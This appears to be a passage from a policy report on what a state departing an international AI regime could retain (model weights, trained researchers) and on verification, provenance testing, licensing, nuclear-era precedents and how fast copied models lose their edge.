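Computer scientists have a method for the smaller problem of proving that one device has erased its memory. In the simplest version, an inspector sends the device enough random numbers to fill its memory and then asks for them back. Random numbers can't be compressed, so the device can return them only if it has overwritten everything else. A second computer can defeat the test by storing the numbers and supplying the answers. Most earlier protocols therefore assumed that nobody else could communicate with the device during the test. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with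 relaxed isolation requirements*, proved that three new protocols work even if a second computer is helping the device, as long as the connection between them is relatively slow.

Such protocols vary widely in what they guarantee. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compared several and found one that erases the full memory and has a formal security proof, while another needs less computing but erases only a small fraction of it. Even the best of them would help only with known machines, such as servers that a licensed site hands back when it closes, and could not reveal an undeclared drive.

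The remaining members would do better to collect evidence before anyone leaves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash, or short fingerprint, of all traffic in and out of a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. An unexplained terabyte of outgoing data would then be hard to hide, but only if the recording had started before the copying. *The Closing Window* recommends similar measures for any model that could be catastrophically dangerous, including monitoring how the developer uses it and continuing to watch for copying, but says that even this may not be enough.

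*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes secure hardware that would hash a model's weights to confirm that the model in use is the one inspectors tested. It estimated that this hardware was one to four years away. The check works on machines that inspectors can reach, and a former member may refuse to let them in. A compressed copy of the weights on two chips would also be much harder to find than a training cluster.

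### Tracing a model's descendants

Even if no one can show that a former member has deleted its copy of the weights, the remaining members might still catch it using them. The former member would probably fine-tune and rename the model, so the remaining members would need to show that the new model descends from theirs.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that requires only sending questions to a model. It measures how often the suspect model's outputs match the original's and compares that rate with the rate for unrelated models. In trials on more than 600 models, the test was right 90–95% of the time when it identified a model as a descendant, and it found 80–90% of the real descendants. These results are good for research, but up to one accusation in ten would be false, which would be awkward in diplomacy. The largest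 model they tested had 4 billion weights, less than 1/200 as many as Large 4.

The laboratory's training records might give the other members better evidence. A language model tends to memorise examples from late in training more strongly than earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this to test whether a suspect model's behaviour, or text it has produced, correlates with the order of the original model's training examples. Developers shuffle the examples at random, so an unrelated model would match the order only by chance, and the laboratory can calculate how likely that is. Unlike some older methods, this one doesn't require the laboratory to plant a secret string in the model beforehand.

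Both tests require access to the suspected copy. A company that sold a service based on the copied model would let outsiders query it, but an intelligence agency that ran it on a closed network would not. A positive result shows where the model came from but not who took the weights, and it is of little use if the weights had already leaked to the public.

### Licences without a switch

A laboratory can give members the weights under a licence that ends when they leave. A state that leaves then loses the right to use the file, although its copy still works.

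A licence does little to stop people copying model weights, as Meta found in 2023. That February it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and the files spread through BitTorrent, which lets users download from one another without a central server. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept downloading them. Within weeks a programmer had written llama.cpp, which ran the models on ordinary computers. Unsloth's guide now explains how to run compressed versions of Large 4 with the same program.

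In a later case, people allegedly used Meta's openly released models for the Chinese military, although the licence prohibited it. Özcan and colleagues cite this as evidence that such licence terms are hard to enforce, and say governments should worry more about who is technically able to get the weights.

Licences have some force against businesses. The licence for Mistral's Large 4 lets companies modify the model and use it commercially, but they need a separate agreement with Mistral to sell hosted access. Companies with customers, bank accounts or offices in member states would have reason to obey a similar term in a joint laboratory's licence, because courts there could act against them. A former member's defence ministry would have much less to fear from those courts. Revoking a licence could therefore keep a copied model out of the members' markets, but the state could keep using it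 at home.

### Tiered release

Nobody can recall weights once they are released, so several authors focus on the decision to release them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) recommended that developers consider releasing powerful models in stages, or giving researchers and auditors controlled access without the weights. Özcan and colleagues want the degree of openness to depend on a risk assessment, with developers publishing weights only if they have credible evidence that they can manage the dangers. The same group found no common standard for this in 2025.

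Mistral released Large 4 in stages, starting with a preview through its own interface. Before publishing the weights, it planned to let cybersecurity experts and government authorities test a version with fewer restrictions, according to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions*. It also gives selected partners a specialised variant, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports. Mistral published the weights only 23 days after the preview. A developer that finds a serious problem during such a period can cancel the release, but after publication it can only offer a better version and hope that people switch.

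These proposals sort models by the harm that a malicious user could do with them. A model could pass such a test easily and still give a former member a large advantage, for instance because it was very good at designing chips. The members of an AI regime would therefore also need to ask whether they would mind a state keeping the model after it left. They might mind less if a similar model was already free to download, because withholding theirs would then achieve little.

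Withholding weights also disadvantages loyal members. Solaiman and colleagues list the advantages of running a model locally, including privacy for sensitive data, freedom to fine-tune and a version that doesn't change without warning. A health ministry with patient records has good reasons to want all of these. The laboratory could give it the weights of a smaller or older model that the other members would be content for it to keep, and offer the newest model only through hosted access.

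## Nationals trained at joint laboratories

Even if a joint laboratory lets member states download only an older model, their scientists will have worked on the newest one. The scientists take that experience home when their stay ends or their government leaves the regime.

### From arrival to return

Suppose a member state lends an engineer to the joint laboratory for three years while her university keeps her job open, an arrangement called secondment. In the first months she would learn to use the laboratory's code and computing cluster and read the records of earlier experiments. By the second year she would be proposing her own experiments, most of which would fail. Knowing about these failures is valuable because developers rarely publish them, and someone who knows which ideas didn't work can spare a new project from trying them. If she helped with a large training run in her third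 year, she would also learn some of the judgement that isn't written down in documents.

An engineer trained at a joint laboratory would also know whom to ask for help. If she met an unfamiliar fault at home, she could ring a former colleague. The remaining members can forbid official contact, but they can hardly stop friends from talking. Even a small project can produce useful contacts. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014), a study of the technical help that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives its members, describes a uranium project in Syria, based on an account from a former inspector. The project went ahead on a smaller scale than Syria had wanted, but Syria still gained contacts among private suppliers who could support a larger programme.

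When an engineer's stay at a joint laboratory ends, the laboratory can take back her laptop, close her accounts and check that she has no copies of code or weights. Her contract can require her to keep particular secrets, but it can't sensibly forbid her to use her general skills, because she then couldn't work in her field.

The other members also cannot keep a departing state's national from going home. Under Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), everyone is free to leave any country, and no state may arbitrarily stop people from entering their own. A state may restrict departures by law if national security requires it, but the UN committee that interprets the covenant said in 1999 that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they know state secrets. A companion covenant on economic rights protects the freedom to choose one's work.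 Where the law allows it, some employers pay former staff to wait before joining a rival. A year's delay might be useful in AI, but a court in a member state could not easily enforce it against someone who had gone home to work for her own government.

The obvious sanction against a departing state, cancelling its nationals' visas, might backfire because it would send home every trained person who might have preferred to stay in the host country.

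States set up international laboratories partly so that people return home with new skills. CERN's founding convention of 1953 lists the exchange of scientists and advanced training for researchers among its activities. Hoos and Irgens, who chair a confederation of European AI laboratories and campaign for a "CERN for AI", count this exchange among six reasons for CERN's success. Scientists come from all over Europe for a time, then take what they have learned back to their universities and companies. A joint AI laboratory that never let its staff go home would lose one of the main attractions of joining.

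### Dubna's Chinese and North Korean scientists

The Soviet Union and ten other communist states founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow, in March 1956, as an eastern counterpart to CERN. The institute studied basic physics with particle accelerators and did no weapons work. China paid a fifth of the budget and sent more than a hundred scientists over the next decade.

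Wang Ganchang was the most senior of them. He arrived at Dubna in 1956, became a deputy director, and led the group that discovered a particle called the anti-sigma-minus hyperon. He went home at the end of 1960, joined the Chinese bomb project a few months later and worked on it under a false name for 17 years. Zhou Guangzhao, a young theorist who had been at Dubna since 1957, also joined the project in 1961. Its designers were then stuck because their calculation of the pressure inside the bomb disagreed with a Soviet adviser's figure. They had repeated the calculation many times without finding a mistake. Zhou used a general argument from thermodynamics to show that the Soviet figure was wrong.

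It is hard to say how much of this China owed to Dubna. Wang had taken his doctorate in Berlin in the 1930s under Lise Meitner, who later helped to explain nuclear fission, and Zhou had learned his physics in Beijing. Dubna gave Wang practice at running a large experimental group and kept both men close to current research, which might have saved the project months. The project would still have had to enrich uranium and test explosives. China left the institute in the mid-1960s, after it had tested a bomb, so it was too late for the other members to use its membership as leverage.

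North Korea was also a founding member, and estimates put the number of its specialists who trained at Dubna and other Soviet institutes at several hundred. Much less is known about what each of them did afterwards. North Korea broke with the nuclear safeguards system, withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and tested a bomb in October 2006. That was 50 years after its first scientists could have gone to Dubna, so the training didn't determine how quickly it developed a bomb.

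By 2006 the first North Korean trainees were old or dead, so their main contribution was probably to teach a second generation and staff the country's nuclear centre at Yongbyon. The Soviet Union supplied a small research reactor there in the 1960s. For the reactor that later produced its plutonium, North Korea followed a British design from the 1950s whose details were public. It needed people who could turn the published design into a working reactor, and it had been training such people for decades.

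### The Soviet advisers leave China

China also learned from Soviet advisers who came to work there, and the Chinese they trained remained after the advisers went home. In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to make one. The following summer three Soviet weapon designers lectured in Beijing on how a bomb worked, while Chinese officials took notes. After relations soured, the Soviet Union wrote in June 1959 that it would not send the bomb, and in July 1960 it announced that it was withdrawing all its experts. About 1,400 left within weeks, including more than 200 from the nuclear industry, and many took their drawings with them.

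China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over four years later. The lectures had given its designers a starting point, but the designers had to work out the details and correct at least one number. Equipment was probably more important than the lectures. Most of the machinery for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou had arrived before the break, and Chinese engineers finished the plant and produced weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. Much less had arrived for the plutonium reactor at Jiuquan, which didn't start up until 1966.

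The gap of two years or more roughly shows how much the deliveries helped, though the comparison is imperfect because the Chinese government had put the reactor on hold to concentrate on uranium. Still, engineers in the same country, many with similar training, got much further where they already had the machines. A state leaving an AI regime would likewise get further with chips it had received before the break.

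### The British at Los Alamos

Britain is the best example of the value of trained people, because its scientists had worked on the bomb itself. Under a 1943 agreement between Churchill and Roosevelt, about two dozen members of a British mission joined the laboratory at Los Alamos. They included William Penney, a mathematician who studied the effects of explosions, and Klaus Fuchs, a German-born theorist who worked on implosion. The US McMahon Act of August 1946 then banned sharing nuclear secrets with any other country, including Britain.

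The British government decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and put Penney in charge. His team largely followed the Nagasaki design, working partly from the manual that the mission's scientists had compiled from memory. They tested the bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952.

France took about as long without any former Los Alamos staff. The training still saved British designers a great deal of work, because they knew which design would work and roughly what it required. But this didn't give Britain a bomb sooner, because the designers had to wait for plutonium. The Americans had kept the British out of the plutonium works at Hanford, so British engineers had to design reactors and a separation plant with little American help. Those plants did not produce enough plutonium for a bomb until 1952.

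A scientist trained at a joint laboratory can also benefit a state that sent no one there. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the Nagasaki bomb, and he worked in the British atomic programme until his arrest in 1950. The members of an AI regime would have to worry about a trained scientist's employers and contacts as well as his nationality.

After Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, Congress amended the McMahon Act, and the United States and Britain resumed nuclear cooperation in 1958. Britain's trained scientists had helped make it a valuable partner again. A state that has left an AI regime might likewise use its experts to negotiate better terms for rejoining.

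### Does nuclear help lead to weapons programmes?

These histories cover only states that built a bomb, so they don't show how often training leads to one. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing many states, including those that received help and built no bomb. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He concluded that states that had received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to get the bomb, especially if they faced security threats. He also concluded that even training scientists raised the risk.

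Fuhrmann's doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), contains an earlier version of the analysis. For every country and year, it counts the agreements that entitled the country to foreign nuclear technology, materials or knowledge. The count never falls, because Fuhrmann assumed that a supplier can't take such help back. He pointed to Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, which destroyed the building but left Iraq with the knowledge it had gained from France and other suppliers.

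The dissertation then estimates the hazard, which is roughly the chance that a state without a weapons programme will start one in a given year. It uses a Cox model, in which the hazard is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(0.106*N* + other factors)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline hazard and *N* is the number of agreements. Each additional agreement raises the hazard by 11% (e^0.106 ≈ 1.11), or by 12% with a different list of programme dates. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, when it began its weapons programme according to the first list. The dissertation adds the eight increases to get a hazard 88% higher, but in this model they multiply, which makes it about 130% higher.

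That is a large effect, but security mattered far more. A state with a long-standing rival had almost ten times the hazard of a similar state without one. On these numbers, the members of an AI regime should worry most about a trained workforce in a state that has such a rival.

The estimate is also fragile. Only 13 or 14 states, depending on the list, started a programme in the period, and the full model fits about a dozen other factors to those cases. When agreements are the only factor in the model, each one raises the hazard by about 2% instead of 11%. Agreements can cover anything from a power reactor to a few visiting students, so counting them can't isolate the effect of training people.

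A government that secretly wants a bomb also has good reason to ask for peaceful help first, so the data would show help coming before weapons even if the help had made no difference. Brown and Kaplow tried to deal with this selection problem by picking out the IAEA projects from 1972 to 2000 that related to nuclear fuel and reactors. Weapons-seekers were involved in far more fuel projects but slightly fewer industrial and medical ones, whereas a general interest in nuclear technology should have led them to take part in more medical and farming projects too.

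In Brown and Kaplow's model, a typical state with an average number of fuel projects (0.7) had a 0.14% chance of having a weapons programme in a given year. With 4.1 projects, the chance was more than five times as high but still only 0.75%. For a state with all the characteristics of Iran in 2000, the same increase in projects raised the chance by 12 percentage points. States with more fuel projects were also somewhat more likely to start a weapons programme three years later, which suggests that the help came first in at least some cases. Brown and Kaplow think the influence runs in both directions.

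Two of their findings complicate Fuhrmann's. Once they included IAEA projects, agreements between pairs of states no longer had a significant effect, though their data start in 1972 and leave out most of the early nuclear powers. Fuhrmann used a running total of help, as if it lasted forever, while they used a yearly count, as if it faded at once. They got much the same results with both measures, so the data don't show how long training stays useful.

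Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argues that the link between civil nuclear programmes and weapons is overstated. States with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely than other states to seek weapons, or to succeed if they did. Miller accepts that nuclear power gives a state useful skills, but says it also brings inspectors and foreign suppliers, who make a secret weapons programme easier to detect, and gives the state more to lose from sanctions. His results don't directly contradict Fuhrmann's, because he tested the effect of power programmes, not foreign assistance.

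Hymans (2011) used the case of Yugoslavia under Tito to argue that civil cooperation can hold back a developing country's ability to build weapons. Emigration is one possible cause, since scientists with foreign training and contacts find it easier to leave a badly run programme. A state that sent its best AI researchers to a joint laboratory would run the same risk.

None of these studies measures how much sooner a state got the bomb because of foreign training, which is what the other members of an AI regime would most want to know. Miller's argument suggests a use for a joint laboratory that its designers don't mention. The other members would know who a departing state's best AI scientists were, and could take it as a warning if many of those scientists went home and, like leading American physicists during the Second World War, stopped publishing.

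### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

AI research has no equivalent of Los Alamos yet, but DeepSeek gives some idea of how much trained people contribute to a national effort. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the careers of the people named on the company's first five papers. Zegart and Johnston matched the names to a public catalogue of research publications and recorded every institution each person had listed. Their update (Hoover Institution, 2026) covers two more papers, on the V3.2 and V4 models.

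| | Five papers, to February 2025 | Seven papers, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People named | 223 | 356 |
| With known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Five years or more in the United States | 9 | 13 |

More than half of DeepSeek's researchers had apparently never worked or studied outside China, so a country with strong universities can train most of a frontier team itself. Foreign experience seems to matter more among the core researchers. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten, about a third, had spent their whole careers in China. The researchers with American experience also had the most citations.

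In the first study, 31 of the 49 people with American affiliations had spent just one year in the United States. Zegart and Johnston had no way to measure how much these people learned in that time. Their update found that people who had stayed longer were no less likely to return to China, but this is a weak test because there were only 13 of them.

The figures are uncertain because the catalogue may have mixed up people with the same name. The 2025 study lists a Wenfeng Liang among those who moved back and forth between China and the United States, but DeepSeek's founder, who has that name, studied in Hangzhou and has no known American career. Other supposed DeepSeek researchers had current posts at a children's hospital in Boston and a drug company. The true number with American training could well be lower, although the method would miss anyone who had studied abroad without publishing.

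The study also looks only at people who had worked for a Chinese company, which makes it look as if nearly everyone goes home. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, followed up on 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one. Both results can be true, because most of the best people stayed while enough others returned to help a strong domestic team. A departing state might similarly lose many of its trained people to better jobs abroad and still get the few dozen it needed.

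A joint laboratory would differ from an American university because its secondees would have jobs waiting at home and their governments would have sent them to bring something back. A much larger share of them would probably return.

### Keeping researchers from leaving

The United States once tried to prevent a return by force. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties and tried to go home. American officials detained him and then restricted his movements for five years, partly in the hope that his knowledge would go out of date. They let him leave in 1955, during negotiations over American prisoners in China, and he went on to build up China's missile programme. The delay may have made his particular secrets less valuable, but it did not reduce his ability to organise research and train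 engineers. It also helped to make Qian, who had applied for American citizenship, a committed servant of the Chinese state.

A five-year delay would matter more in AI, but few scientists would join a laboratory whose host might detain them, and few governments would send them. The precedent would also encourage other states to detain foreign scientists.

States more often use exit restrictions on their own citizens. The Soviet Union refused exit visas for years to people who had worked with secrets. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. Soon afterwards The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some of its staff. A state that left an AI regime could restrict its returned scientists in similar ways, which would stop the remaining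 members from luring them back, so exit restrictions help the departing state more than those members.

### What a draft superintelligence treaty would ask of scientists

The most detailed proposals for controlling AI researchers come from people who want to stop frontier research altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban work on more capable general models until the danger has passed. *Article VIII* of the related draft treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book restricts, among other things, improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that would make them more capable or more efficient. This restriction covers nearly everything a researcher seconded to a joint laboratory would learn there.

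Under *Article IX*, the international agency could interview researchers, track where they work, and place its own auditors inside risky organisations. Member states would have to punish banned research at home. *Article X* protects whistleblowers, including researchers, and family members who help them or are at risk. Protecting relatives matters because a scientist who reports a secret project in their own country may have parents or children living there.

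The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, has proposed such an agreement. It warns that even a few researchers who move to a country outside the agreement could give a project there a disproportionate boost. The proposal would therefore bar member states and their citizens from funding, hosting, teaching or otherwise helping banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who broke the rules abroad would risk arrest. Governments would discourage those with sensitive knowledge from travelling to hostile states, as the United States already does for staff at some important research offices.

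These rules might deter a citizen of a remaining member state from moving to a state that had left, but they would have much less effect on a scientist who had gone home to one. Her government would no longer be helping the agency to find or interview her, and could protect her from arrest as long as she stayed there. She could lose the chance to attend conferences or work abroad, which would be a serious loss for a scientist but perhaps a bearable one for a well-paid official.

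Such rules would be awkward for another reason in a regime built on sharing. The draft treaty treats frontier research as dangerous wherever it happens, so it can restrict everyone equally. A joint laboratory would train people in that research for years, then have to tell some of them to stop because their government had left. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying research bans, but leaves open which research the bans should cover. Deciding that would be the hard part of applying a ban to a joint laboratory's former staff.

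### Paying scientists to do something else

The MIRI group also proposes paying former AI developers to work on safer research, which would make it more expensive for a hostile state to hire them. Governments tried something similar after the Soviet Union collapsed, when thousands of weapons scientists were suddenly earning very little and Western officials feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. According to a note to *Article IX*, it grew out of the Nunn-Lugar programme, which the US Congress had created a year earlier to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The centre began work in 1994 and funded civilian projects by former weapons scientists, often paying them directly so that their institutes couldn't keep the money. A sister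 centre opened in Ukraine.

In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber tested whether Western grants made Russian scientists less willing to work for rogue states. They surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria. Those with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, and Ball and Gerber concluded that the assistance was reducing the threat.

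The result is encouraging, but scientists who would consider a job may not take it, and some may have hidden their true views from an interviewer. Western funders also chose whom to support, and may have favoured people who already liked working with the West and would have turned North Korea down even without the funding.

The programme also depended on the Russian government's consent. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the Moscow centre and did so in 2015, and the headquarters then moved to Kazakhstan. The members had designed the centre to keep Russian scientists out of other countries' weapons programmes, and it could do little about Russia's own. The same limit would apply to an AI regime. Grants might dissuade a returned scientist from working for a third country, but her own government could offer her more money, a large computing cluster and an appeal to patriotism.

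Redirection would probably work better before scientists go home. When CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024, researchers at Russian institutes lost access, but those who found a post at an institute elsewhere could carry on. A joint AI laboratory could offer nationals of a departing state a permanent job and help with residence permits for their families during the notice period. Some would still decline because they had ageing parents at home or feared that they could never safely visit again.

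## How fast retained assets age and what delayed transfer gains

Trained scientists and copied weights both lose value as AI improves elsewhere. If they lose it quickly, the other members of an AI regime could protect themselves by delaying the transfer of new models and methods, so that a departing state leaves with only old ones.

### How far the frontier moves in a year

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. If a state had left a regime in April 2025 with a copy of a model as good as OpenAI's o3, then the highest scorer, its copy would have been 15 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released a year later.

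Models used to age more slowly. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated the rise at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year after. At those rates, a model copied now would fall eight points behind in a little over six months, rather than the year it would have taken in 2023.

The model weights a departing state keeps give it an advantage only until open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up. The members therefore need to know the open-weight lag, which is how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

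Epoch AI has estimated this lag twice with its index. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same model's hacking skills and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry placed GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka (2026) counted the days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

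| Date | Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 93 days |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI has only a few such networks and treats the longer figure as weaker evidence, but that figure may be more relevant to a state that wants AI agents to do long jobs. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through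 most of 2025.

The general figures are imprecise too. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157 on Epoch AI's index in July 2026, a level the frontier trend had reached about five months earlier. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 155 to 160 for that score, which would put the lag between three and seven months. The four-month estimate from May may also be a little low, because Epoch AI also put that gap at 8 points, and the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points at 14 points a year.

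The lag may soon grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that it could reach nine months. The United States had made it harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American companies were getting better at stopping others from training on their models' outputs. Raschka's more recent figure of three months shows no such growth, though a chip shortage would mostly affect models still in training.

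All these estimates describe the past. A four-month lag means today's best public model matches the best closed model of four months ago. A departing state would want to know how long public developers will take to match today's best model, and they will need longer if closed models have just improved sharply. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

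### What is left after a delay

Suppose a joint laboratory finishes a frontier model today. Public models match it after *L* months, and members receive its weights after *d* months. A member's copy then beats anything it could download for at most

max(0, *L* − *d*) months.

To enjoy all of that time outside the regime, the state would have to leave on the day the weights arrived.

| Open-weight lag (*L*) | No delay | 3-month delay | 4-month delay | 12-month delay |
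|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 months | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 months | 9 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 24 months | 24 | 21 | 20 | 12 |

At the May 2026 lag of four months, a three-month delay leaves one month of advantage and a four-month delay leaves none. But the loyal members wait as long, so after four months the laboratory would be offering them a model no better than one they could download for free. They might still want the joint model because they know what went into its training, but that is a much smaller attraction.

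Delaying transfers works better if members also have hosted access to the newest model. A state that leaves then loses that access and has to use its own copy, which is *d* months behind, or the best public model, which is *L* months behind, whichever is better. If *L* is four, leaving sets the state back at most four months, however long the laboratory delays its transfers. A one-year delay would deter leaving no more than a four-month delay, and it would annoy the loyal members.

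Even a state that could run only small models would not stay far behind for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

### If the regime stops its competitors

The lag is short because companies outside any AI regime keep training strong models and publishing the weights. A successful regime might end that, for example by enforcing the 10²⁷ FLOP limit that MacAskill's draft sets for outsiders.

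Outsiders under such a limit could still catch up by improving their methods and data. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, makes this point about limits on training compute in general. If the joint laboratory uses *k* times as much compute as outsiders can, and methods become *g* times more efficient each year, the outsiders will match its model after about

*L* = log *k* / log *g* years.

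With ten times the compute and methods that improve threefold a year, *L* is 2.1 years. Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 200 times the limit in MacAskill's draft, could be possible by 2030. Outsiders would need nearly five years to match that. They might need longer, because fewer large developers would be working on new methods and the members would keep theirs secret.

A four-month delay would hardly matter in such a world. The laboratory would have to withhold its weights for years to make a copy worthless on departure, and loyal members would then receive models far behind the ones they were paying to train. A state gains more by leaving with a copy when the regime is better at holding back the regime's competitors. A ban on open release would increase that gain, because the copy would stay ahead of everything the state could download until it trained or stole something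 better.

### The cost of missing new methods

A departing state's engineers also stop learning the laboratory's new methods. Suppose each year's improvements let developers train an equally good model with a third of the compute. After two years, a state that had learned nothing new would need 3 × 3 = 9 times as much compute as the laboratory to train the same model.

Researchers disagree about how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls. Ho and colleagues estimated that it halves about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. Their central estimate is equivalent to a nearly threefold improvement a year, while the smaller total that Gundlach and colleagues found is equivalent to about 2.1 times a year.

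| Estimate | Improvement per year | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues' total, spread over 11 years | 2.1 times | 4.4 times as much |
| Ho and colleagues' central estimate, rounded | 3 times | 9 times as much |
| Ho and colleagues' fastest rate, halving every five months | 5.3 times | 28 times as much |

The leading training run of 2028 is projected to cost $6.6 billion. If cost rises in proportion to compute, a state using 2026 methods would have to pay about $59 billion for the same result at the middle rate, or about $185 billion at the highest, so few states would try.

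These figures overstate the loss, because a departing state can still read published papers. If papers supplied half of the progress, measured in doublings, the ninefold penalty would fall to threefold. States with little computing power would also lose less, since Gundlach and colleagues found that new methods help most in large training runs.

A state that only wants to repeat what others have done may need much less compute than these rates suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Three months later, DeepSeek released an updated version of its R1 model that had the same score and used about an eighth of the training compute. General progress could not explain an eightfold reduction in three months. The companies worked differently, the compute figures are estimates, and a latecomer may be able to learn from the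 leader's published work or its model's outputs. A state that had left the regime would have some of the same advantages.

### Old models can still do harm

A copy of a model can remain dangerous after it loses its competitive value. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, then six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't yet received the updates, so their browsers were still vulnerable even though better models existed elsewhere.

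AISI regards the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. A delay of a few months helps if software companies use it to repair their products. The same delay would help much less against a model that helped people make biological weapons, because governments would need years to build up vaccines and protective equipment. The members would have to test each model for such abilities and withhold the dangerous ones, however old they are.

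Old models also remain useful for ordinary work. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, the research firm RedMonk argues that practical users should care less about raw capability than about whether a model is good enough for the job. A tax office with a copy that translates letters well can keep using it after someone releases a better model. The *L* − *d* model measures only a departing state's lead over others, which matters for who wins an AI race. It therefore misses much of what the state could do with its copy.

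### Choosing a delay

A fixed delay is the easiest to write into a treaty and lets members plan ahead. But the open-weight lag could soon be twice what it was when they signed. If the lag is four months, a six-month delay makes the transfer worthless, and if it is nine, the transfer still gives three months of advantage. The members could adjust the delay every quarter, but they would argue over the measurements, since even the estimates from July 2026 ranged from four to seven months. They would also have to agree when to start counting, because developers may hold a finished model for months before announcing it.

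Companies already delay releasing weights. RedMonk found that developers are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and that their reasons have shifted from safety reviews to commercial judgement. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model but took 96 days to publish those of Llama 3.1. Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October, Epoch AI ranked it the best open-weight model for cyber tasks.

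The laboratory could instead release a model's weights once it has put a successor into service, so that the delay depends on the pace of its own research. The rule needs a careful definition of "successor". On Epoch AI's index, 13 models held the top score in turn between September 2024 and June 2026, or one every seven or eight weeks. Some barely improved on the last, as when GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points. The delay would average less than two months if every new leader counted as a successor, and a little over four months at the current pace if a successor had to score at least 5 points higher.

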